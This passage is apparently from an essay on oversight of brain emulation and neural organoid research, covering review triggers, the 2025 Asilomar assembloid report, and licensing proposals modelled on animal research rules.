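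Connecting two circuits should require a new review, even if each has already passed one. Organoid researchers face the same issue when they join several organoids into an "assembloid". *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, from the 2025 Asilomar Conference, reports that current assembloids usually combine two to four types of organoid, but that nothing prevents researchers from adding more. It also notes that local committees review individual proposals and can't easily monitor the combined effect of many laboratories' advances. Emulations may be even harder to monitor, since a team could download two approved models and connect them in an afternoon.

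Participants at the 2025 Asilomar Conference proposed deciding in advance which combinations of size, complexity and function would trigger an ethical review. Size alone would be a poor trigger, because a hunger circuit of a few thousand neurons might deserve more scrutiny than the human-scale cerebellar model on the K computer. More useful triggers for emulations would include connecting a circuit to a model of cortex or thalamus, adding signals for reward or bodily need, and emulating any part of the upper brainstem.

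Outside oversight could follow the rules for animal research. In Britain, scientists need a licence for experiments that could make animals suffer, and an ethics board first weighs the harms against the benefits. Birch suggests similar rules for organoids that are sentience candidates, or a ban on particular types. For AI, Birch proposes licensing companies whose work creates even a small risk of artificial sentience, and regulating for credible future developments as well as current technology. A full licence would probably be excessive for most work on an isolated cerebellar patch, and a short public record of the circuit's connections, inputs and total running time would be enough. Researchers who want to emulate a working brainstem should have to justify the project before the first run.
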